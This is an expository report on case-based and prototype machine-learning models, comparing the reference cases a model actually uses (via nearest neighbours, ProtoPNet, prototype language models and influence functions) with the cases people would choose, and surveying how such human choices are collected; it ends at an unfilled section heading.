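# Do people prefer the cases a model actually uses? Comparing model-selected and human-selected evidence

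## Models that decide by comparing cases, and the question of agreement

A case-based model is a machine-learning system that makes a decision about a new input by comparing it with earlier examples, which it can show to a user as the reason for the decision. A hospital might use one to read chest X-rays. The model labels a new X-ray "pneumonia" and displays the stored X-ray it ranked as most similar, from an earlier patient who had pneumonia. The doctor agrees with the label, but she can't see what the displayed X-ray has to do with her patient. She would have justified the label with a different X-ray, one that shows the same cloudy patch low in the right lung.

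A *reference case* is a stored example that the model compares with the new input, or that appears on screen to explain the output. The *model-selected evidence* is the set of reference cases that contributed most to the output, by some stated measure. The *human-selected evidence* is the set that people would choose to justify the same output, and *agreement* is how much the two sets overlap. In the hospital example, the two differ even though the label is right. How much that matters depends on how the model used the stored X-ray.

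### From an image to a distance

A neural network receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Comparing two X-rays value by value works badly, because nearly all the values change if the patient stands slightly to the left. So the network puts the grid through many layers of arithmetic, and a layer near the end produces a shorter list of numbers, called the *representation* of the image. Training adjusts the arithmetic over many labelled examples until the lists for pneumonia and healthy lungs are easy to tell apart, without anyone specifying what each number should stand for.

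The distance between two such lists can be measured like the distance between two points on a map. Suppose the representation had only two numbers, and the new X-ray was at (3, 4). A stored pneumonia X-ray at (3, 5) is 1 unit away, another at (0, 4) is 3 units away, and a healthy one at (6, 8) is 5 units away. A model that copies the label of the nearest stored case outputs "pneumonia" and shows the X-ray at (3, 5). The doctor may well choose the one at (0, 4). Real representations work the same way but are longer. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used 512 numbers for photographs of butterflies and moths.

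The simplest rule is to copy the label of the nearest case. Other models keep a limited set of *prototypes*, learned points that each stand for a typical example or part of one. They score how close the new input is to each prototype and take a weighted sum of the scores. The amount one reference case adds to the total is its *contribution*. The survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) separates explicit prototypes, which come from particular training images, from implicit ones, which lie close to the representations of a group of typical images. With an explicit prototype, the doctor sees all or part of an X-ray whose representation the model used in its computation, whereas an implicit prototype belongs to no patient, so she sees a stand-in for it.

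### How case-based models developed

Researchers wrote case-based programs long before neural networks supplied the representations. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace the field to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding. They name CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner developed at Yale in the early 1980s, as the first system that might be called a case-based reasoner. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Another early system, HYPO, used legal precedents to build arguments for both parties in a dispute. Case-based reasoners generally find a similar past case, reuse its solution, check the result and store the new experience. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks before, and who reuses the earlier diagnosis. They add the condition that the important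 symptoms caused the reminding, and not something like the patient's hair colour. We can easily assume this of a physician, but it becomes the main difficulty when a network determines which cases count as similar.

Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) argued in *The Bayesian Case Model* that older case-based reasoning systems did not discover structure in unlabelled data and might not scale to data with very many features. Their model sorts a dataset into clusters and describes each cluster by one real observation, its prototype, and the few features that matter for that cluster. They point out that a moviegoer who shares our taste in horror films is a useful guide to horror films, whatever she thinks of cartoons. The user sees both the example and the respects in which it is typical, whereas the image models that came next show only the example.

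The best known of these models is ProtoPNet, the "prototypical part network" that Chen, Li and colleagues built to recognise 200 species of birds in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It holds ten prototypes per species, each for a small patch such as a head or a wing bar. Training moves each prototype onto the nearest patch of a real training photograph of the same species, so a user can look at it. Given a new photograph, the network finds the best-matching patch for each prototype and combines the similarity scores in a weighted sum for each species. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954 and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447, a difference that counted towards the right answer.

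A large family of part-prototype models followed. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on them, 42 on images and only two on text. Prototype-based language models of substantial size are very recent. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 1.6 billion parameters that form each next word or word-piece from a small set of active prototypes. On average, these matched ordinary models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. Because a passage of text can continue in many ways, their prototypes are implicit, each standing for a neighbourhood of training contexts instead of a single one.

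The people who built these systems expected users to understand them because people also reason from cases. Aamodt and Plaza cite psychological studies in which both learners and experts use past cases. Kim and colleagues point to fire officers, who match a new fire to typical ones and do what usually worked, and Chen and colleagues point to radiologists, who compare a suspected tumour with prototypical images of tumours.

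This is a good argument for the format but a much weaker one for the content, because a person and a network can both reason by "this looks like that" while disagreeing about what looks like what. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) point out that for ProtoPNet's reasoning to make sense to people, two image patches must look similar to the network if and only if they look similar to a human. The format doesn't guarantee this in either direction.

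### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can fail the doctor by lacking *plausibility* or *faithfulness*, the standard terms from work on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. The doctor found the X-ray on the hospital's screen implausible, but she cannot tell by looking at it whether it was faithful.

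An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies a plausible reason for each output, with no guarantee that it is faithful. They think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst kind when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation sensible, and assumes it describes how the model actually made the prediction.

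The same thing is possible with reference cases, as Liu and colleagues describe. A developer could train a second network purely to imitate human judgements of visual similarity and use it to pick the image on the screen, while the original network still produces the labels. The images would look right to people, but Liu and colleagues write that the display then "becomes persuasion rather than justification", because the images come from a representation that had no part in the prediction.

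Asking people is therefore the wrong way to find out whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge this would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that users decide better with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. They also advise assessing how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

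### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

A *built-in explanation* consists of the parts from which the model computes its prediction, while an *after-the-fact explanation* comes from a separate method applied after training. ProtoPNet's explanations are built in, since the similarity scores shown to the user are the numbers that go into its weighted sum. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on classifying chest X-rays, contrasts ProtoPNet on this ground with methods that highlight pixels afterwards. In an ordinary network, each training example leaves small traces across a great many parameters, so its effect has to be estimated. Ley and colleagues note that such estimates can differ from the result of actually retraining the network without the example.

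Some systems retrieve cases using the model's own representation but don't use those cases to decide. Liu and colleagues trained an image network on part of a set of 3,166 chest X-rays, and it distinguished pneumonia from normal lungs with 97.3% accuracy. To justify a label, they retrieve the training X-ray with that label that is nearest to the new image in the network's representation. This is closer to the network's computation than an explanation from a second network would be. However, the final layer computes the label from the new image's representation alone, so deleting the retrieved X-ray from the archive would change the explanation but not the label. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) instead feeds a trained network's representation into a simple case-based classifier, which makes the prediction. In tests with seven language models, accuracy remained largely comparable to that of the original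 models.

A user who sees two X-rays side by side cannot tell which of these arrangements produced them. Even an explanation that is built into the model may not show how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg say the claim that an explanation is built in still has to be verified. They recall that researchers assumed attention weights, the numbers by which a language model weighs earlier words, were inherently explanatory until experiments cast doubt on this. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, add that a network can produce an explanation alongside its prediction without using it, in which case the explanation is still a rationalisation, though it comes from inside the model. They ask that the explanation come before the prediction and lead to it by a simple operation.

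ProtoPNet's scores meet that demand, but the pictures that accompany them may not. *Keep the Faith* (2023) compares ProtoPNet's heat maps, which mark a small region as the part that matched, with a close approximation of Shapley values, a way of dividing a score among all the pixels that produced it. In the networks compared, which included one for detecting pneumonia, the prototypes drew on most of the image. The box drawn around the bird's head is therefore at best weakly faithful, even though the score is faithful. In Ley and colleagues' language models, whatever the prototypes fail to capture of the representation passes to the output as a remainder. Where that remainder is large, a list of active prototypes is a correct but incomplete account.

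### Three questions about one pair of X-rays

Comparing the doctor's X-ray with the model's therefore involves three questions, which call for different kinds of evidence.

- *Which cases did the model use?* The answer lies in the computation, and no one's opinion of the cases bears on it.
- *Which cases would people choose?* Only people can answer, and it matters which people. A radiologist and a layperson may well pick different X-rays.
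- *What does a match between them show?* This is the hard one. Model and doctor may have arrived at the same X-ray because of the same cloudy patch, or for unrelated reasons, or because someone trained the model to retrieve images that doctors like.

A mismatch between the model and the doctor is no easier to interpret, because the model may be relying on something irrelevant to the disease or on a real sign that the doctor overlooks.

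Mismatches can arise even in a model that is right nearly every time and hides none of its cases, largely because of what training rewards. An ordinary classifier is trained to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs, and nothing in that goal determines which pneumonia X-rays should lie near each other. ProtoPNet's training does reward each image for having some patch near a prototype of its own class and for staying away from the prototypes of other classes. But "near" again means near in the representation, where any feature that helps separate the classes can bring a patch and a prototype together.

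Hoffmann and colleagues showed that ProtoPNet can match image parts that look nothing alike to a person. They took bird photographs that the model classified correctly and added noise, too faint for a person to notice, that was designed to shift the match. The prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach, in one case more strongly than it had matched the head before, and the model still classified every photograph correctly. Their other experiment tested a problem that could arise without deliberate tampering, when data come from different sources. They compressed the training images of half the species and trained new networks. On test images of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply when the researchers supplied the uncompressed version, which looks almost the same to the eye. Traces of compression were affecting the similarity scores, and the display did not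 show this. Viewers can notice an absurd match between bird parts, but Hoffmann and colleagues worry that they may miss one in medical images.

Sometimes a case is relevant but the person can't see why. Elhadri and colleagues stress that a match between two patches doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced it. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) respond by showing several training patches for each prototype, so that a viewer may notice that all of them are the same shade of blue. This helps, but the viewer still has to guess the common property. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that people read a human-like purpose into whatever a model displays, and that even an accurate account of the computation misleads them if that purpose is wrong. For example, a doctor who sees two X-rays together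 will assume that they are being compared for their lungs.

The case that people find most similar can also have the wrong label. Liu and colleagues asked paid online workers which of two images looked more like a third, and they allow for workers choosing the image from the wrong class. If those two images were the only stored cases, a nearest-case model would have to disagree with such a worker to label the third image correctly.

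## Finding out which cases the model used

Before comparing the doctor's X-ray with the model's, we need to know which X-rays the model used. A model can use an X-ray in two ways. Some models compare the new X-ray with stored ones every time they make a prediction, and anyone with access to the model can read off how much each comparison contributed. An ordinary network makes no such comparisons. Its training X-rays affect its later predictions, but researchers can only estimate by how much. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, ProtoPNet and prototype language models allow the direct reading, though it is incomplete in each case. For other models, researchers usually estimate the effect with influence functions.

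### Nearest neighbours on top of a network

The simplest way to get a readable calculation is to keep a network's representation and replace its last step. *Wrapper Boxes* does this for text. The researchers first train a language model as usual, for example to recognise toxic statements. They run all the training texts through it once more and store the representation of each from the layer just before the one that produces the label. They then discard that last layer and put a nearest-neighbour classifier in its place. For a new text, the classifier finds the k stored texts with the closest representations and lets them vote:

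score of a label = number of the k nearest cases that carry the label

In a weighted version, closer cases get a larger vote. Either way, we know exactly how much each reference case contributes. In the unweighted vote, each neighbour with the winning label contributes 1, and every case outside the nearest k contributes 0.

The same paper tries two other classifiers. A decision tree sends the new text through a series of thresholds to an end point, then assigns the most common label among the training texts that reached the same point. Those texts determined the output, but they may not be the ones most similar to the new text. The other classifier sorts the training set into two or three clusters and assigns the label of the nearest cluster centre. Because a centre is an average and not a text, the researchers have to show members of the cluster instead, and a cluster can contain thousands.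 The nearest-neighbour version changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for each of three language models on two tasks. Even the cluster version lost less than three percentage points.

*Wrapper Boxes* states that these explanations are faithful to the new classifier, not to the original network. The two share a representation but use different decision rules, and they sometimes label the same text differently. If a hospital takes the label from the original network and only displays the neighbours, it is showing X-rays that had no part in the decision. The neighbours explain the label only if the new classifier uses them to produce it.

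The neighbours explain the label only if the distances are taken as given. Those distances come from a representation shaped by the whole training set, including cases that never appear among the nearest k. Whether a short distance reflects the kind of similarity a person would assume needs separate testing.

### ProtoPNet's weighted sum

ProtoPNet works with parts of images, so its calculation has one more step. Chen and colleagues resize each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, and the network turns it into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each with its own list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. For each of its 2,000 prototypes, the network measures the distance d to all 49 patches and turns it into a similarity:

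s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when a patch matches exactly. A distant patch scores close to zero, and the score rises steeply as the distance shrinks. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. If ε is small enough to ignore, the score of 3.954 for the clay-colored sparrow's head corresponds to a distance of about 0.14, and the score of 1.447 for the Brewer's sparrow's head corresponds to about 0.55.

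The score of a species is then a weighted sum over all the prototypes:

score of species k = Σ w(k, j) · s(j)

Here s(j) is the similarity of prototype j, and w(k, j) is the weight connecting it to species k. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. At those starting weights, the clay-colored sparrow's head adds 3.954 to its own species' score and subtracts 1.977 from each of the others. The Brewer's sparrow's head subtracts about 0.72 from the clay-colored sparrow's score. The last stage of training adjusts only the weights. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes the same arrangement for any measure of similarity, so it does not depend on the logarithm.

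A prototype's contribution is thus the product w(k, j) · s(j), so a prototype can match a patch very well and still contribute little because its weight is small. The side-by-side pictures make it natural to rank prototypes by similarity, but this may produce a different list from ranking them by contribution. In this report, only the list ranked by contribution counts as model-selected evidence.

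A prototype starts as a free list of numbers that belongs to no photograph. The step that ties it to a real photograph overwrites those numbers:

p(j) ← the training patch of the same species that is nearest to p(j)

After this projection, the prototype is identical to the representation of that patch, so the picture stands for the numbers in the sum. The replacement could make the predictions worse, but Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it can lower the correct label's score only by a limited amount. The main condition is that the prototype moves a short distance compared with its distance from the patches of the image being classified.

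The projection determines which patch is used in the comparison, but it doesn't identify the photographs that shaped the prototype. Many photographs influenced the prototype's position during the earlier stages of training, and the one displayed is only the closest at the end. If two photographs of a wing bar are almost equally close, only one becomes the reference case, although both may have shaped the prototype about equally.

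### A language model with prototypes and a remainder

Ley and colleagues introduced the language model PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling) in July 2026. Its prototypes rebuild the representation, and an ordinary output layer turns the result into scores. PRISM can't use ProtoPNet's design directly because a separate weight between each prototype and each of the tens of thousands of word-pieces in its vocabulary would make the last layer far too large.

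Call the representation of the text so far z. The model first computes the cosine between z and each prototype, a measure of whether the two lists point in the same direction. It sets negative values to zero, keeps the k largest, and drops the rest. These values are the activations a(i). The active prototypes, each multiplied by its activation, add up to an approximation of z, and whatever is missing is the *residual* r:

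z = Σ a(i) · p(i) + r

The output layer W multiplies z to give one score for every possible next word-piece. Because multiplication distributes over a sum, the scores split in the same way:

scores = Σ a(i) · W p(i) + W r

Each prototype therefore adds a definite amount to the score of each possible next word. Ley and colleagues show this with a children's story in which Timmy learns that a broken thing can be fixed "with a little", where the next word is still to be predicted. Of the sixteen active prototypes, one that responds to stock phrases supplies most of the support for "bit", one for practical actions raises the score of "help", and another raises the scores of "love", "care" and "effort".

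PRISM has no projection step, since its prototypes stand for neighbourhoods of training contexts. Users see the passages on which a prototype is highly active, but no passage has its own term in the sum. We know exactly what the prototype contributed, but it is linked to any one passage only by how close the two are. Training encourages this closeness because prototypes can otherwise drift into directions that help prediction but resemble no real context.

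How much the list of prototypes explains depends on the residual. Suppose the prototypes give "love" 4.0 and "glue" 3.0, and the residual gives "love" 0.5 and "glue" 2.5. The model outputs "glue", by 5.5 to 4.5, although the prototypes alone favour "love". A user who saw only the prototypes supporting "glue" would see real contributions to its score but would not know that it won because of the residual.

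To estimate how often this is likely to matter, Ley and colleagues removed either the prototypes or the residual from a model with 124 million parameters, trained on simple stories. The model's loss, the penalty for poor predictions that training reduces, was 1.25. Removing the prototypes raised it by 8.08, and removing the residual raised it by 0.64, about half the original loss. So the prototypes contribute most of the prediction, but the residual's contribution is not small. The residual matters more when fewer prototypes may be active, so a list short enough to read leaves more out. Removing the residual raised the loss by only 0.20 when 64 prototypes could be active, but by 0.95 when 8 could. These are averages, so a study that takes PRISM's prototypes as model-selected evidence should record the residual's share for each output it uses.

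In the same experiments, Ley and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without the objectives that tie prototypes to training contexts. The loss hardly changed (1.2513 against 1.2435), but the evidence changed a great deal. For a sentence about a yummy birthday cake, the top prototype favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter" in the version with those objectives, and "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" in the version without them. This matters for the comparison with people because two models can predict almost equally well even when only one of them offers cases that make sense to a reader.

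Adding prototypes to a finished model works less well than training with them from the start. When Ley and colleagues attached them to an ordinary pretrained model, the prototypes accounted for 60% to 72% of the support for the correct next word-piece, compared with 94% in a model trained with prototypes throughout. Even in that model, the prototypes sit only at the output, so they show which contexts supported a word but not the earlier computation that activated those prototypes rather than others.

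### Influence functions for ordinary networks

The natural way to measure a training example's effect on an ordinary network is to remove the example, retrain the network, and see whether the prediction changes. Doing this for every example in a large training set would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate the effect instead.

The approximation starts from a network whose parameters minimise the average loss over n training examples. Imagine giving one example z slightly more weight in that average. The best parameters shift a little, and so does the loss on a new input x. The *influence* of z on x is the rate at which that loss changes:

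influence of z on x = − g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The gradient g(z) describes how the loss on z would change if each parameter rose slightly, which gives the direction in which z pulls the parameters. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H gives the parameters' movement, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. Multiplying that movement by g(x) gives the change in the loss on the new input.

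Suppose the model has a single parameter, and let g(z) be 3, H be 6 and g(x) be 2. The influence is −(2 × 3)/6 = −1, so giving z more weight would lower the loss on x, which means z helped. Removing z reduces its weight by 1/n. With 100 training examples, the formula predicts that this would raise the loss on x by 0.01.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) describes the conditions that influence functions depend on. The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and that the parameters have reached that point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. The derivation also assumes that the effect of changing a training case's weight is linear all the way to removing the case. The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert, so researchers estimate the product of its inverse and a gradient, and they often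 add a constant, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. Many also consider only some of the parameters, such as those in the last layer.

Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. On a very small network that classified irises from flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly, the two methods ranked the training examples almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. They had trained that network with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, and without it the correlation fell to 0.508. In another comparison, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The quality of the estimates also varied with the input they chose to explain. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, retraining itself gave noisy answers,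 so it was not a reliable standard for judging the estimates.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and questioned the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence estimates. If a validation measure is unreliable, a low correlation with it is hard to interpret as a failure of influence functions. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the estimates any safer to rely on, because it leaves us without a good way to tell when they are right.

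The estimates are also sensitive to the input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) points out that only the gradient g(x) in the formula depends on the new input. A small change to the image alters this gradient and can reorder the training examples. The problem grows with the number of input values, which is very large for an X-ray.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that part of the trouble is asking how much an example contributed to a model, which someone who has only downloaded the finished model can't go back and find out. They can instead measure how *sensitive* the model is to that example now. Wei and colleagues propose training the finished model a little further, once with the example and once without, and taking the difference in its output. Networks usually stop training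 before they reach a minimum, so further training changes them anyway, and subtracting one run from the other removes that effect. The result also depends on the random order of the data, so they average over several runs.

By this standard, a formula that needs less computation did surprisingly well. It leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients, g(x)ᵀ g(z). It approximated the effect of a small amount of further training well, but got worse as the training went on. Influence functions were more consistent but never matched this formula's best result. A study of agreement should therefore state what its influence ranking estimates, because a doctor looking at case A will probably assume that the model learned this from case A, which is a different claim from saying that the model would change if we trained it more on that case.

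### Why influence picks strange examples

Even an accurate influence ranking can produce cases that look like a poor justification. Training examples with a wrong label or an odd appearance have a high loss, so they strongly affect the parameters and many predictions. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. These included only 2,704 different examples. The model gave their correct labels an average probability of just 0.168, which means it misclassified most of them.

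Their correction divides the influence of an example by the size of the change that it causes in the parameters:

relative influence = influence / ‖H⁻¹ g(z)‖

The corrected score depends on whether an example pushes the parameters in the direction that matters for this particular input, not on how much it shifts the model overall. Geometrically, the correction compares the angle between two vectors and ignores the length of one of them. A second version, which divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself, gave similar results. With the correction, the same 10,000 searches returned 8,582 different examples, with an average probability of 0.929.

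Barshan and colleagues also trained a network to guess the language of a surname, and it correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. For this prediction, plain influence returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai. Relative influence returned names ending in "kov", such as Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Haryukov. Most people would find the first list bizarre and accept the second straight away.

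Barshan and colleagues removed the top example under each method, retrained the digit classifier, and measured the change in the loss on the image they were explaining. The average change was 0.0106 for plain influence, 0.0084 for relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour, so the second list, from relative influence, is not the more faithful one. The correction reduced the effect on the prediction by about a fifth and the effect on the parameters tenfold. Whether that is a good trade depends on the reader. Barshan and colleagues say that a developer hunting for mislabelled data wants the strange examples. An end user probably wants the typical ones, though the researchers didn't test this with users. A study that reports high agreement between people and relative influence should mention that the correction already favours the kind of examples people find natural.

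### Different methods, different cases

The two formulas in the surname example are closely related, and methods that draw on different information differ much more. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of scoring language models' training documents, across five tasks and seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods use gradients, including influence functions. Three use the model's internal states, two use embeddings (representations from a separate language model), and three count shared words.

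Methods produced similar rankings only when they used the same kind of information. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings, for example, were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth then tried an easier test, in which they used one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Between kinds, it passed 65% only when the researchers paired shared words with embeddings. These patterns were similar across models, so the disagreement is not specific to one model.

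Even related methods can rank a full set of documents differently. Influence functions and plain gradient similarity produced full rankings that barely correlated, although each method predicted well which of two documents the other would rank higher. The rankings differ because of how the Hessian redistributes the scores.

The lists differ in what the matched documents have in common. Word counting often matched documents because they shared an instruction template, regardless of topic. Gradients, internal states and embeddings tended to group documents by the behaviour they called for. For example, they put refusals of unsafe requests next to questions about the model's knowledge cutoff date, which have almost nothing in common except that both require the model to address its own limits. A person asked to justify a refusal would be unlikely to pick a document about cutoff dates, but someone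 who wanted to know what the model had learned might find it very informative.

Schoenegger and Roth didn't try to establish which method is right, and their results can't settle it. The results do rule out treating one kind of method as an easy substitute for another. Embedding similarity calls for particular caution because the embeddings in this comparison came from a different model, so a match between people and those embeddings would be weak evidence about the model under study.

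### From all the cases to a short list

Methods for finding which cases a model used usually score more cases than anyone will read. For example, a model might add up the contributions of ten reference cases, A to J. Cases A to E have the predicted label and add 4.0, 2.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0 to that label's score, for a total of 10.0. Cases F to J have a rival label and add a total of 7.0 to that label's score. The screen has room for only three cases and shows A, B and C.

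Those three cases supply less than half of the 17.0 points that went into the decision, although they look like a thorough explanation because they supply 8.0 of the winning label's 10.0 points, or 80%. The label won by 10.0 to 7.0, but the screen shows none of the rival's 7.0 points. Every case shown is genuine, yet the doctor doesn't learn that five stored patients pointed to another disease, which might have made them hesitate.

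*Wrapper Boxes* describes three options for when a decision depends on many cases. A designer can show all of them and overwhelm the user, show a few and accept an incomplete explanation, or let the model use only a few and accept some loss of accuracy. A shortened list can contradict the prediction. If seven neighbours vote four to three, the nearest three may all carry the losing label. The paper's remedy is to show the nearest few cases whose majority label matches the prediction, but the user then can't see that the vote was close.

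Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, keep both sides in the account. They fit a simple linear model to a network's representation and rewrite its preference for one option over another as a sum over the training cases:

margin of a over b = Σ α(i) · ( r(i, a) − r(i, b) )

The coefficient α(i) depends on how the representations of case i and the new input relate, and r(i, a) is the recorded value of choosing option a in that case. Positive terms support a and negative terms support b, so the signs automatically reveal any opposing cases. In the example above, the terms would add up to a margin of 3.0.

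Some coefficients can be negative, and a negative coefficient can't be read as a measure of a case's relevance, even though the sum is still correct. The sum also gives the fitted linear model's score rather than the network's, as with wrapper boxes. Yan and colleagues prove that the linear model and the network must choose the same option if the fitted margin is more than twice the largest difference between their scores. With a margin of 3.0, this guarantee holds if the scores differ by less than 1.5.

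For influence estimates, picking the few highest-ranked examples seems the obvious choice. In January 2026, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, reported that it often does worse than picking at random. Their test checks whether the chosen examples, taken together, pull the model in the same direction as the output they are meant to explain. They try to rebuild the gradient of that output as a weighted average of the examples' gradients, and compare the size of the original with the size of the error:

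relevance = average of ‖g(x)‖² / average of ‖g(x) − Σ t(i) g(i)‖²

The weights t(i) can't be negative and must add up to 1. On the decibel scale, 0 means the examples do no better than guessing zero, and every 10 decibels below 0 means a tenfold larger squared error.

They applied this to three small language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, choosing ten examples for each of 1,000 outputs. The examples that two gradient-based estimates ranked as most influential scored about −22.9 and −22.3 decibels. Random examples scored −2.6, and examples ranked by shared words, using a standard search formula called BM25, scored +22.2. Larger models may behave differently.

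Barshan and colleagues identified the likely reason. The top of an influence ranking is full of examples with very large gradients, and an average of large gradients pointing the wrong way is far from the target. The top examples also repeat each other. In one case Schoenegger and Roth looked at, the naive list contained several nearly identical prompts.

The ten *least* influential examples scored −0.14 decibels, better than random. Schoenegger and Roth explain that removing such examples would hardly change the prediction, which suits an explanation meant to support it. But any set of examples with gradients close to zero would score about 0 decibels, because its average is close to a blank guess. The score shows that these examples do not harm the reconstruction, but it is not a reason to show them to anyone.

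Schoenegger and Roth propose choosing examples that are both highly ranked and different enough to represent the rest of the top 100. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance. For the gradient-based estimates, this added only two or three decibels in most settings, and the lists still scored far below random selection. For the word-overlap ranking, which was better to begin with, it raised the score from 22.2 to about 30.

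Schoenegger and Roth also checked the score against a small amount of extra training on the chosen examples. Over the full range of scores, it barely correlated (0.09) with whether that training made the original output more likely. Among lists that scored above 0 decibels, the correlation was 0.58, so the score is informative mainly for lists that are already relevant. They stress that the score does not measure faithfulness. BM25 chooses passages without using the model, and they can't rule out that those passages had little or no influence during training, for instance because the model had already learned the same thing from others.

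## Asking people which cases they would choose

The doctor in the hospital example would have shown a different X-ray. A study needs many such choices, recorded so that researchers can compare them with the model's list. The wording and layout of the question affect the answer. People searching an archive may choose differently from people comparing two images, and "Which is most similar?" doesn't mean the same as "Which would justify this label?"

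### Ways to collect the choices

The most direct way is to let people pick from a pool of cases. This yields human-selected evidence from the same candidates that the model ranked. But nobody can look through thousands of X-rays, so someone has to cut the pool down first, which may remove the case a doctor would have liked best. The doctor's choice also doesn't show whether the runner-up was nearly as good or useless.

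A *triplet judgement*, in which people say which of two candidates is more similar to a reference image, is much easier to make. Liu and colleagues asked 80 online workers to make 50 such judgements each about butterflies and moths. For chest X-rays, they asked 100 workers to make only 20 each, because a pilot study had found X-rays more tiring to compare. Researchers can combine many such answers into a map that places similar items close together. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), participants made 3,600 judgements about 30 words. A map fitted to 90% of the judgements predicted the rest with 75% accuracy, which was also how often participants agreed with one another.

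Triplets have two drawbacks. An archive of 1,000 X-rays allows almost 500 million questions, so any study covers only a tiny sample. More seriously, people have to choose even when neither candidate resembles the reference, so a triplet never shows that a case is good enough to justify anything. *VICE* (2022) uses a version without a reference, in which people pick the two most similar of three objects, and suggests that this may make them consider more aspects of each object. The version with a reference suits explanations better, because there is always a new input to explain.

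In a *head-to-head comparison*, people see two candidate justifications, usually from two different methods, and pick the better one. This is a good way to choose between methods, but the result is only relative and can mislead. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) compared seven image systems, including ProtoPNet and a later relative called TesNet. TesNet won 73% of its comparisons when people chose the prototype that marked a more relevant part of its subject, and 72% when they chose the closer match between a prototype and a region of a new image. The researchers then repeated both experiments with new pairs and added the options "Both" and "None". People accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes but only 43% of its matches. Its win rates had been almost equal even though its matches were only the best of a poor group.

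A rating avoids this problem because people judge one pair at a time, on a scale. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, asked participants to rate how similar each of ProtoPNet's prototypes was to the image region it matched. Davoodi and colleagues object that such ratings are unreliable when people don't agree on what the points of the scale mean, and *VICE* raises the same concern.

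People who see only one explanation also have nothing to compare it with. When HIVE's participants saw one of ProtoPNet's predictions at a time with its explanation, they believed 73% of the correct predictions, but also 54% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what we already believe or have just heard. In their main task, participants therefore saw four predictions with their explanations and had to find the correct one, so they couldn't just accept whatever they were shown.

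Sometimes people have already chosen cases in the course of their work. Judges cite earlier cases in their judgments, and researchers can compare those citations with the cases that a model retrieves. These choices were made by experts, had real consequences, and were open to challenge by the losing side. But the record leaves out the cases that a judge considered and didn't cite. She may also cite a case because it binds her court, because a lawyer raised it, or to explain why it doesn't apply. Researchers therefore can't assume that the judge found every cited case similar, or that every uncited case would have been a bad choice.

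### Similar, typical or convincing

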